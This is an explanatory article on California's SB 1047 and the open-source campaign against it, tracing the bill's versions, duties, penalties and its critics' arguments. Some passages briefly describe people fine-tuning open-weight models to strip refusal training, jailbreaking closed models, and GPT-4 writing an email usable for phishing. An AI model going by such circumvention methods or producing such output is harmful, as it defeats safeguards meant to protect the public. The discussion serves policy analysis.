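# The open-source campaign against California's SB 1047

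## What SB 1047 would have required, and why it mattered for open models

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Developers above a very high spending threshold would have had to test their models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and write plans to prevent it. The state's Attorney General could have sued those that failed to comply.

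Much of the resistance came from people who make, fund or build on open models, which anyone can download. Their main complaint was that the bill would hold a company responsible for what strangers do with a model it has given away, even though the company cannot control them.

### Open weights

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts over many examples. Some companies keep the weights private and let the public send requests to the model through a website or a programming interface (API). Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call these models "open source", though the training data and code may stay private.

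Publishing a model's weights makes the model easier to customise. The usual method is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the finished model on additional data. For example, users can add text from a language or culture that the original training data left out, according to a July 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency. Fine-tuning typically takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, whether the purpose is useful or harmful. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the same weights that users can change. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and anti-tampering methods can at best make this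 onerous.

A company that keeps its model's weights private can see users' requests, cut off a user, patch the model or withdraw it. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people hold. Taking the files down from a hosting site such as Hugging Face does not help much, because people who have already downloaded them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party who could stop the copying. Users can also run an open model on their own machines without sending data to the developer. Hospitals and banks like this because it keeps their data confidential, but it also prevents the developer from seeing misuse. Labels and watermarks do not solve this problem, because users can strip them out, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

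Users can also get round the safeguards on closed models by "jailbreaking" them with clever prompts, and some companies sell fine-tuning through their APIs, which NTIA counted as another way round the safeguards. A very large open model generally needs a commercial data centre to run, so a legal takedown request can be sent to the data centre's operator. Fine-tuning the largest models also takes expertise, which limits their misuse mostly to well-resourced groups. SB 1047 dealt only with models of roughly that size. Releasing the weights of such a model still meant losing control of it, but considerably fewer people could exploit that directly than with a model that runs on a laptop.

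### The author and the sponsors

Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote SB 1047, had tried out the idea in September 2023 with SB 294. This was an "intent bill", introduced too late in the year to move through the normal process and meant mainly to draw comments. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office, describes the outline. Developers above some level of computing power would have had to test their most advanced models and disclose their safety plans to the state, and would have faced "strong liability" for damage from foreseeable safety risks. The outline also included identity checks on large cloud customers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. All of these provisions returned in some form in SB 1047.

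The 2023 announcement did not mention open models. By February 2024, Wiener was promising an advisory council for them. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* described the bill as applying to a "small handful" of companies whose models would be substantially more powerful than any that then existed.

Three groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risks from AI; Economic Security California Action, which based its case on the market power of large technology companies; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation later renamed Encode. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winners and the two most cited researchers in machine learning, supported the bill from the start. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, which its members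 had before their first vote, described the bill's aim as avoiding "the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms".

### Which models, and which harms

This section describes the enrolled version of the bill, which both houses passed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Earlier versions differed, in places greatly.

A "covered model" was one whose training used both more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) and more than $100 million of computing. The developer would reasonably estimate the cost from average cloud prices on the day training began. A sufficiently large fine-tune of a covered model also counted. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have set the operations threshold by regulation, while the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation.

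The duties all turned on "critical harm", which had four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- conduct by a model under little human supervision that would be a serious crime if a person did it, where the result is mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more;
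- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, also had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from model output that merely repeated information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The second was harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to what that software could do. The third was harm that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable.

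It is debatable how much these exclusions would have protected open developers. The first resembles the idea of marginal risk in NTIA's report, which counts only the danger that open weights add to what people could already do. But NTIA's baseline included closed AI models, whereas the bill compared a model only with sources *other than* covered models and their derivatives. A developer could not have pointed out that a rival's covered model gave the same answer. The last exclusion includes the word "release", so a developer could have enabled a harm by publishing the weights. The supporters' own *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the malicious actor could have done the same damage without the developer's help. That is plausible, but the prediction rests on the phrase "but-for cause", which does not appear in the bill.

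### What a developer would have had to do

Before training a model, the developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build the capability for a "full shutdown" (which covered only the copies the developer controlled), and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out tests for whether the model, or modified versions of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and explain how those tests accounted for post-training modifications. This term covered any later change to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools and removing its safeguards. Senior staff had to ensure that employees followed the protocol. The developer had to review it every year and publish it, with redactions only to protect public safety or trade secrets, or to comply with confidentiality laws.

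Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to the model. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

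SB 1047 would have required every developer to anticipate modification and misuse. A closed developer that guessed wrong could have patched its model the next day, but an open developer could not have added precautions to copies that people had already downloaded. The bill also called for a yearly re-evaluation of safeguards, which an open developer could have acted on only in its own copies and its next version.

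Several duties continued after release:

- From 1 January 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance each year, and the developer would publish a redacted report.
- A chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General, the first within 30 days of the model's first use or release.
- The developer would report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. Incidents included stolen or escaped weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, wherever these demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.
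- Employees, contractors and even unpaid advisers could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation. The protection extended to warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

Operators of large computing clusters would also have had duties, chiefly to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for "a member of the open-source community", would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance.

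### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General could have sued for penalties. Developers would have faced the main penalties only for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. A late audit report that did none of these things would not have qualified, though the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order compliance.

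The ceiling was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. For a model right at the edge of coverage, with $100 million of training compute, the sums are:

- first violation: 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million at most;
- later violations: 0.30 × $100 million = $30 million at most.

Courts could have set penalties below these maximums, which rose with the cost of training. A $500 million training run would have meant ceilings of $50 million and $150 million. A $10 million penalty is small compared with half a billion dollars in harm, but developers faced greater exposure from the monetary and punitive damages the Attorney General could also seek, which the percentage caps did not limit.

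In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Open developers would therefore have been compared with closed ones. They also could not have used licence terms to pass their liability under the bill on to users, because it voided any contract clause that shifted that liability onto people in exchange for access to the product.

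### Twelve versions in seven months

A California bill starts in its author's house, either the Senate or the Assembly, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. One or more policy committees hear it, then the Appropriations Committee if it would cost the state money, and then the full house votes. The other house repeats the process. If the second house amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor. Committees and authors can amend the text at nearly every step, and they amended SB 1047 ten times.

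Someone who attacked or defended the bill on 1 July 2024 was talking about the text of 20 June, and what they said may have been true of that text but not of the one the governor received. The dates, steps and votes below come from FastDemocracy's legislative tracker page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the same twelve dates.

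| | Date (2024) | Version | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 February | Introduced | Wiener's original text |
| 2 | 20 March | Amended in Senate | Author's changes before the Judiciary Committee hearing |
| 3 | 8 April | Amended in Senate | Followed the Judiciary Committee's vote, 9–0 |
| 4 | 16 April | Amended in Senate | Author's changes before the Governmental Organization Committee hearing |
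| 5 | 30 April | Amended in Senate | Author's changes before the Appropriations Committee hearing |
| 6 | 16 May | Amended in Senate | Followed the Appropriations Committee's vote, 5–0; the Senate passed this text on 21 May |
| 7 | 5 June | Amended in Assembly | Author's changes before the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee hearing |
| 8 | 20 June | Amended in Assembly | Followed that committee's vote, 8–0 |
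| 9 | 3 July | Amended in Assembly | Followed the Judiciary Committee's vote, 9–1 |
| 10 | 19 August | Amended in Assembly | Followed the Appropriations Committee's vote, 11–3 |
| 11 | 22 August | Amended in Assembly | Changes on the Assembly floor |
| 12 | 3 September | Enrolled | Final text after both houses had passed the bill |

No committee member in either house voted against the bill until July. The largest late changes came on 19 August, when amendments removed the planned Frontier Model Division and the certification under penalty of perjury, according to the official digests on CalMatters' *SB 1047*. The digests of the last two versions differ by little more than a word or two.

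The enrolled bill reached Newsom on 9 September. He had until the end of the month to sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature. The legislature could have overridden a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. It would have had 60 days to do so, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

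## February to May 2024: the bill as introduced and the first objections

### The text of 7 February

The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was harder on open models than the one that reached the governor seven months later. It had no dollar threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model likely to perform about as well on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. It also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability".

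Nobody was known to have trained a model that large. Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the biggest so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. But training gets cheaper every year, and the performance clause could bring a model under the bill however little it had cost to train. Developers of open models had particular reason to worry, because much of their work consists of building smaller models that match older, bigger ones.

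The bill's duties depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning it could be used to enable harms much the same as those later listed as critical harms. A capability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". But it counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it.

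The bill also created the Frontier Model Division, an office in the state's Department of Technology that would receive developers' certificates, write safety guidance and charge fees to cover its costs. The Division would appoint an advisory committee on open-source AI, but most of the committee's work would fall outside what the bill regulated. The committee would write evaluation guidelines for open models without hazardous capabilities, look into tax credits for open models the bill did not cover, and advise on future legislation. Its listed tasks did not include helping anyone publish the weights of a covered model.

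### Vouching for a model that strangers could change

Suppose a company planned to train a covered model and publish its weights. Under the February text it would have gone through these steps:

1. Before training, the company decides whether it can make a "positive safety determination". This means it can "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model will have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for post-training modifications. If it can, it certifies this to the Division under penalty of perjury and explains why.
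2. If it cannot, it may still train the model, but only after it has put cybersecurity and a full shutdown capability in place, adopted a safety and security protocol, and implemented all the guidance that the bill recognised. It must not start if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains.
3. After training, it tests the model and tries again to make the determination.
4. If it still cannot, it may release the model only with reasonable safeguards that prevent people from causing critical harm with the model or with a derivative of it. It must not release the model at all if an unreasonable risk remains.

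Open developers would have run into trouble at step 1. Before training a model, a company had to determine that the model would lack the dangerous ability even in a copy that someone else had altered. Because post-training modification included removing safeguards, training the model to refuse dangerous requests would have helped very little. The Judiciary Committee's analysis concluded that most developers would probably be unable to make this determination before training.

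A company that kept its weights private could enforce its safeguards by controlling access to the model, which an open developer could not do. The bill also required every covered developer to re-evaluate its safeguards periodically, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. This was a further problem for open developers, because users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards.

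The shutdown rule was also unclear. It covered all copies and derivatives on machines in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without saying that the person had to be the developer. The Judiciary analysis described a duty to be able to stop the model and its copies "on all computers and storage devices". On that reading, no one could have released the weights of a model that lacked a safety determination. The enrolled version limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled.

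The people who fine-tuned a released model had almost no duties of their own. The February text placed the safety determination on the developer of the original model, however much anyone else had changed it. (Later versions set a threshold above which the fine-tuner became the responsible developer.)

The bill did leave a way to publish weights. Its supporters' web page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that a developer could open-source any covered model after running safety tests and reasonably determining that it lacked the hazardous capabilities. That is a fair reading of steps 1 and 3. The two sides disagreed about how many large models could pass. Most open releases would go ahead after some paperwork if hazardous capabilities were rare and tests could detect them. But if nobody could rule them out with confidence, the exemption was useless to open developers, who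 had no second route. In early 2024 no one had tested a model of this size, so neither side could show that it was right.

### Why the authors counted modified models

Wiener said that good testing already works this way. In CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), a transcript of the hearing on 23 April, he described "red teaming", in which a company brings in outsiders to attack its model and try to "change it into something problematic". He said companies already did this and he wanted all of them to do it in a reasonable way. The bill's definition of hazardous capability matches his account, since it refers to experts who modify a model to demonstrate what it can do.

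He also argued that the next generation of models was hard to predict. In his statement to the Judiciary Committee, he said that average performance rises fairly predictably with computing power, but performance on any individual task is less predictable. Because existing models showed warning signs, he considered it prudent to test larger ones before release.

This reasoning applies more strongly to open models than to closed ones, because testing before release is an open developer's last chance to act on what a modified version can do. Open developers could accept this and still object to the rest of the bill, because the February text also made release depend on ruling out a danger or on safeguards that would hold after modification.

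### Dean Ball's objections

Two days after the bill appeared, Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at Stanford's Hoover Institution, published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". He thought the performance clause would cover start-ups as well as large companies, because open developers compete on efficiency. He also argued that no one could honestly make the safety determination. Developers can forecast a model's benchmark scores before training, but models often pick up specific abilities that no one forecast. General-purpose tools are also useful to criminals for the same reasons they are useful to everyone else. He pointed out that Apple could not guarantee that a MacBook would never be used for a cybercrime.

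To show how hard it would be to exclude misuse, Ball asked GPT-4, in deliberately broken English, to write an email from the IT director of a wastewater plant telling staff to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote the email, which a hacker could have used for phishing. But the example doesn't fit the bill very well, because Ball himself thought GPT-4 might fall below the threshold for a covered model. If it did, the harm did not require access to a covered model, so writing the same email would not count as a hazardous capability in a covered model.

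Ball's case about release was stronger, though he overstated it. He listed the rules that would stop people from using a model or its derivatives to cause critical harm, and concluded that they made it "impossible to open source". But he left out the list's opening words, which required only "reasonable safeguards". A court might have decided that publishing certain weights was reasonable, or that a safeguard anyone could delete did not count, and a company about to spend $100 million on training would not have known which. His broader claim about all new open models was wrong for the many small ones that came nowhere near 10^26 operations or equivalent performance.

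Ball also wrote that whoever signed a mistaken certificate would be guilty of a felony. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified, but opponents were still repeating the claim in the summer. In April the economics blog Marginal Revolution published his shorter version, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), which described the bill as concerned with models that cause "tens of millions in damage", although the figure in the bill was $500 million.

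### What the Senate changed

By the Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 April, about forty groups had registered support for the bill, among them AI safety organisations, start-ups and an ironworkers' council. Nine had registered opposition, all of them business or trade associations. No publisher of open models, university or venture firm was among the opponents.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the main opposing coalition. It argued that the bill created a catch-22 because developers could not train a model without a safety determination, and could not make the determination without training the model. The committee's analysis pointed out that this misread the bill, which told developers to determine *whether* they could make a positive safety determination. Those that could not were free to train under the other rules. The California Chamber's news report after the vote, on its advocacy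 site, still described the determination as something developers had to make before training. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made the same mistake in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, but it also raised an objection much closer to the open developers' concern, that developers would have to consider harms caused by any user of any app built on their model.

Chamber of Progress also told the committee that exempting derivative models from the safety determination would help incumbents, an argument open-model advocates rarely made. The exemption put much of the responsibility on the original developer, so the group argued that companies would find it easier to build on an existing giant's model than to train a rival from scratch.

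The committee's staff agreed with some of the criticism. They called the bill's definition of a covered model unclear, asked who would choose the benchmarks, and said that the guidance requirements were "arguably overly vague". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wanted a stricter bill, with the $500 million floor removed and stronger provisions for outside audits.

The changes made in March and April were mostly clarifications:

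- The 20 March text measured performance against a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and dropped the vague clause about "otherwise similar general capability". Wiener also agreed to take "in 2024" out of the basic 10^26 test, so that it would apply to models trained in any year.
- The same text protected developers who made a good-faith error in a safety determination, if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied.
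- The April amendments renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", and let the Division advise developers on whether their model was covered or qualified for the exemption.
- They also strengthened the whistleblower process, stated that the Attorney General could seek punitive damages, and deleted a clause on joint and several liability (under which each defendant can be made to pay the whole sum). Wiener said that existing law already covered it.

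None of this addressed the open developers' main complaint, which was about changes strangers made to their models. The good-faith protection didn't help much either, because a company that had published its weights could stop operating only its own copies. The exemption survived the Senate, but the Assembly's privacy committee proposed eliminating it in June.

### The vote of 21 May

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1. The co-sponsor Economic Security California Action (2024) announced the vote that night, leading with CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, which even Chamber of Progress liked.

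The committee hearings help explain the margin. On 23 April only two groups spoke against the bill, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet. The Chamber's witness briefly mentioned "the impact on open source development" among several other concerns, and TechNet's witness said he looked forward to working on amendments. Scott Wilk, the committee's vice chair, said that much of the subject was "over our heads", which was why he had abstained in the Judiciary Committee. He was now voting yes because he would rather err on the side of safety and because the federal government was not acting.

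Ball had a less charitable explanation. In a June interview, he guessed that many senators had barely looked at the bill and voted for it because Wiener was a powerful ally. Wilk's remark fits the first part of that guess, but the Judiciary Committee had given its members a detailed 38-page analysis that included objections. A simpler explanation is that the bill applied to no existing model, so nobody had to comply immediately, and few of its later opponents had turned up. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, which defended the bill, did report that people on Twitter were saying it would ban open-source AI, or all AI. But Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that she had not expected the bill "to move quickly".

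### The objections sharpen

Around the time of the vote or shortly after it, a coalition of organisations and individuals wrote to Wiener and the legislature. Their *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which the think tank R Street Institute hosts, must have been written between May and 20 June 2024. It mentions the findings of the US Senate's AI working group, which Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* dates to May, and criticises the limited duty exemption, which was gone from the bill after 20 June.

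The signatories conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They argued that as the leading models grew past the threshold, companies would face liability incompatible with giving software away, and open releases would fall further and further behind.

The phasing-out argument would have worked better against the February text, whose performance clause had no cost test and would have caught cheap models too. By the time of the letter, the bill had a $100 million cost test as well as the 10^26 threshold. The signatories complained elsewhere in the letter that computing costs fall so quickly that a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape regulation. If that was right, open developers could do the same, and would lag behind the frontier but not be shut out.

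Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, discussed the bill in mid-July in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*. He expected it to make organisations "even more wary of releasing their weights", because they could be liable for harm from future derivatives. He also objected to regulating models rather than the systems that people build with them. Open developers publish a model and little else, whereas a product like ChatGPT contains several models and other software. A large company could therefore rearrange its system to suit a legal definition of "model", while the open community would have to rebuild its tools. Lambert thought closed systems had probably caused most of the harm from language models so far, so he found it odd to burden open developers more heavily.

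That last point carries less weight against SB 1047, which addressed catastrophes that had not yet happened rather than the harms of existing chatbots. Lambert was nonetheless optimistic about the politics. He wrote that the Federal Trade Commission, leading academics and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz all favoured open models, and that both parties distrusted big technology companies. Those companies included Meta, which published the best-known American open-weight models.

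## June to August 2024: who campaigned, and how

Few founders or investors paid attention to SB 1047 while it was in the Senate. Opponents began to organise around the time of the 21 May vote. By August the bill's critics included the main American publisher of open-weight models, two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, several famous AI researchers and Zoe Lofgren, whose congressional district covers much of Silicon Valley. They campaigned mostly in public, through open letters, opinion articles, podcasts and petitions.

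### Start-ups and their investors

Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law, in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), that he and others had talked to Wiener's office early on and went public because they thought it was underrating their concerns. He objected most to the perjury clause. People often swear to past events, he said, but developers would be swearing to a forecast that a judge and jury might read differently ten years later. Engineers who followed "effective accelerationism", a movement that sees no reason to fear or regulate AI, were also trying to rally opponents. Wiener held a town hall on 30 May and promised changes for open developers, including an exemption from the shutdown duty for models they had released.

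The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z, ran the most elaborate campaign. It managed $42 billion, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. On 19 June it published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), a podcast interview with Anjney Midha, one of its partners. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law pursuing people who misuse models. He compared holding developers responsible for modified models to blaming a car maker for accidents in cars that drivers had altered. He credited open publication for the whole current wave of AI, because Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built on it. He told listeners to read the bill, phone their Assembly member and post on Twitter, which he said legislators read.

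Some of the interview was careless. Midha warned that the 10^26 threshold would soon catch start-ups, because ever smaller models would match the abilities of a 10^26 model. That was a fair criticism of the Senate's text, but by 19 June Wiener had removed the performance clause and added the $100 million test. Midha replied that the dollar test had the same basic flaws, since it still regulated models and left unclear which costs counted. The enrolled version counted only the cost of computing. But *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, pointed out that $100 million buys more computing as it gets cheaper, so companies can train more powerful models without being covered. Midha's interviewer said the bill would have treated a 1990s Apple Macintosh G4 as a national security threat, which confused a computer's speed with the total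 work of training a model. A G4 managed at most a few billion operations a second, so it would have needed around a billion years to reach 10^26 operations.

The firm also launched a campaign website, where it claimed that the bill would let China take the lead in AI and offered a form letter to send to legislators. In its own open letter, the firm predicted a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business. In September, the *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto used the same phrase.

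Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that backed Airbnb and Dropbox, joined the campaign on 21 June with a letter to the chairs of two Assembly committees. More than 140 founders signed it, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024); other accounts put the number at over 130. Luther Lowe, the accelerator's head of public policy, said that the letter was put together in less than 48 hours and was the voice of "Little Tech". The amended bill had come out only the day before the letter, so few signatories can have spent long reading it.

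Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes the founders as wanting responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". They also claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, which Wiener flatly denied. The signatories included firms working in healthcare and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Companies like these rarely train models on the scale the bill covered, but many start-ups build on free models, so they had reason to care whether Meta kept releasing its models.

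Wiener went to Y Combinator's headquarters in late July to make his case. Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also spoke there. She said that open-weight models let smaller companies bring their ideas to market. This helped the bill's opponents, though the remarks Understanding AI quoted were about open models in general and did not mention the bill.

### Meta's letter

Meta had the most at stake of any open developer. Until June it had mostly let trade groups speak for it. On 25 June Rob Sherman, a vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, set out its objections in a five-page letter to Wiener, key lawmakers and Newsom's staff. Korte and Gardiner (2024), in Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy*, reported that the company had never before spoken out on AI regulation at state level. Its argument ran as follows:

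1. The bill would make developers liable for situations they are not equipped to prevent. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot control how other people use them.
2. Developers would have no agreed way to show that they had done enough. Sherman wrote that the benchmarks for such safety tests did not exist, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use.
3. Faced with that risk, companies would stop publishing their models.
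4. Start-ups and small businesses would lose one of their main ways to compete, and the market might narrow to a handful of models.

The Washington Examiner, in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, quoted Sherman's complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Wiener answered that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open-sourcing. Both statements were true, but neither addressed Meta's argument that the bill would discourage open releases and indirectly hurt start-ups.

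The first step overstated the duty. The text in print on 25 June required "reasonable assurance", which the bill distinguished from certainty, so a developer would not have been liable merely because someone misused its model. But the duty extended to modified copies, including those fine-tuned to remove the safeguards. Understanding AI concluded that Meta's lawyers might decide the only safe way to comply was not to publish. The company could have argued in court that an open model's benefits outweighed its risks, but it was unclear whether the bill let a judge weigh them, and corporate lawyers tend to advise caution when one reading of a law could cost millions.

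Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and defended the bill, accepted that it might stop some releases. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he said. That is a good answer if a developer has tested its model and found a serious danger, but a weaker one if it has found nothing and its lawyers are worried about what a jury might think later.

Meta would not have had to decide right away. On 23 July it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version was then the most powerful open-weight model. Meta said training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a successor would have needed about 2.6 times as many to reach the threshold. If training costs rose past $100 million but Meta could still afford them, Understanding AI expected the law to split the market between stronger closed models and much weaker open ones. If computing became cheap enough, the law might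 never apply to open models.

When he released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why the company had an interest in publishing its models. He said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers had standardised on them, and had gained from other people's improvements to its free software. Meta therefore had commercial reasons to keep publishing. It would have weighed them against the legal risk, and nobody outside the company could know whether they would outweigh it.

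### The AI Alliance and the trade groups

The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities launched by IBM and Meta, had opposed the bill since May. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked how a developer could shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The alliance argued that few models, if any, would qualify for the limited duty exemption, since fine-tuning can add almost any capability. It wanted lawmakers to make the exemption workable, limit the remaining duties to situations that developers control, and add explicit exceptions for open releases.

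These were sound objections to the Senate's text, and Wiener addressed some of them quickly. He had removed the performance clause by 7 June, dropped the exemption on 20 June, and by July had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Developers still had to consider what other people might do to a model after release. The Alliance's charge that the bill would freeze open models at their 2024 level became much weaker once a model could fall outside the bill because it cost less to train.

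The trade groups worked more steadily in Sacramento. Chamber of Progress started a petition in mid-June and ran a campaign page that collected quotations from other opponents. It also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because computer code is speech, and a rule that stops developers from releasing a model restrains speech before publication. That argument fits open weights better than closed models, because the bill could have barred developers from publishing the weights. It was unclear whether courts would treat a file of numbers as protected speech, and the veto left that unresolved.

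Think tanks on the right also opposed the bill. The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) argued on 12 June that it would shut out challengers and entrench a few large companies. The coalition letter that foresaw a "phasing out" of open models also argued, in the International Center for Law & Economics' copy, *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), that losing access to future open models could set back safety research. Researchers use open models to study how AI systems work inside and how to make them safer. Supporters could reply that researchers would keep every model already published, but those would be less and less like the systems people worried about.

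In August the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) listed what it called "excessively harsh penalties", including possible imprisonment and the use of a "kill switch". The bill required developers to build the kill switch as a safety feature, so it was odd to list it as a penalty.

### The researchers

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research group, made the fullest case for regulating applications instead of models. The same model can tutor a child or write a fraudulent email, so he thought the law should deal with harmful uses. He wanted California to outlaw non-consensual deepfake pornography, set standards for watermarking AI-generated content, and pay for more safety research. Ng, in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, then explained why he thought SB 1047 especially bad for open source:

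- Developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, an analysis of harms that leading researchers disagreed about.
- They would have to take "appropriate" steps against misuse of modified copies, including by sophisticated attackers, when experts had no agreed idea of what those steps were.
- A jury might decide years later that precautions taken in good faith had been unreasonable.
- A five-person board at the Frontier Model Division could charge fees, set standards and change the point at which a fine-tuned model came under its oversight. Large companies could lobby the board, and open-source contributors without revenue could not.

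Ng's complaint about uncertainty was well founded. Meta had made nearly the same complaint, and so did groups friendlier to the bill. His argument about applications was harder to apply to SB 1047. It works well when a business stands between the model and the person harmed, because the state can regulate that business. But the bill was about weapons and attacks on infrastructure, where the person misusing the model is already committing a serious crime and may be beyond the reach of the law. With an open model, there may be no company in between. The central question is whether developers can do something useful before release that the police can't do afterwards.

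Wiener told Goldman (2024), in Fortune's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that other California bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination, adding, "You can't do everything in one bill." Ng said he had given Wiener feedback in a call but seen little result.

In June, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He said that without open-source AI there would be no start-ups and no academic research on large models, and added that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely 2024) quoted him as an example of the opponents' hyperbole. LeCun's prediction depended on open models disappearing, but the bill did not affect any model then in circulation, so start-ups could only have been harmed by the absence of later,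 larger ones.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had called the bill "troubling" by early June. On 6 August Li (2024) published a longer criticism in Fortune, with a headline describing the bill as well-intended but harmful. She argued that developers cannot foresee every possible misuse and should not be held responsible for it. She also wrote that the shutdown requirement would "devastate the open-source community", since anyone building on a model would fear that its developer might switch it off. She supported regulation in general and offered to work with Wiener on a different bill, as Fortune China (2024) also printed. Her shutdown argument was out of date, because the then-current text of 3 July had already narrowed the requirement, and a company running downloaded weights on its own servers was outside it.

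Lovely accused her of repeating a16z's talking points and noted that the firm had recently invested in her start-up, which the article didn't mention. The start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million by late September, according to Fortune (2024). Her institute at Stanford also took money from Google and IBM. Readers should have known about the investment, but it doesn't settle whether she was right. Developers without any tie to a16z were making the same point about foreseeing misuse.

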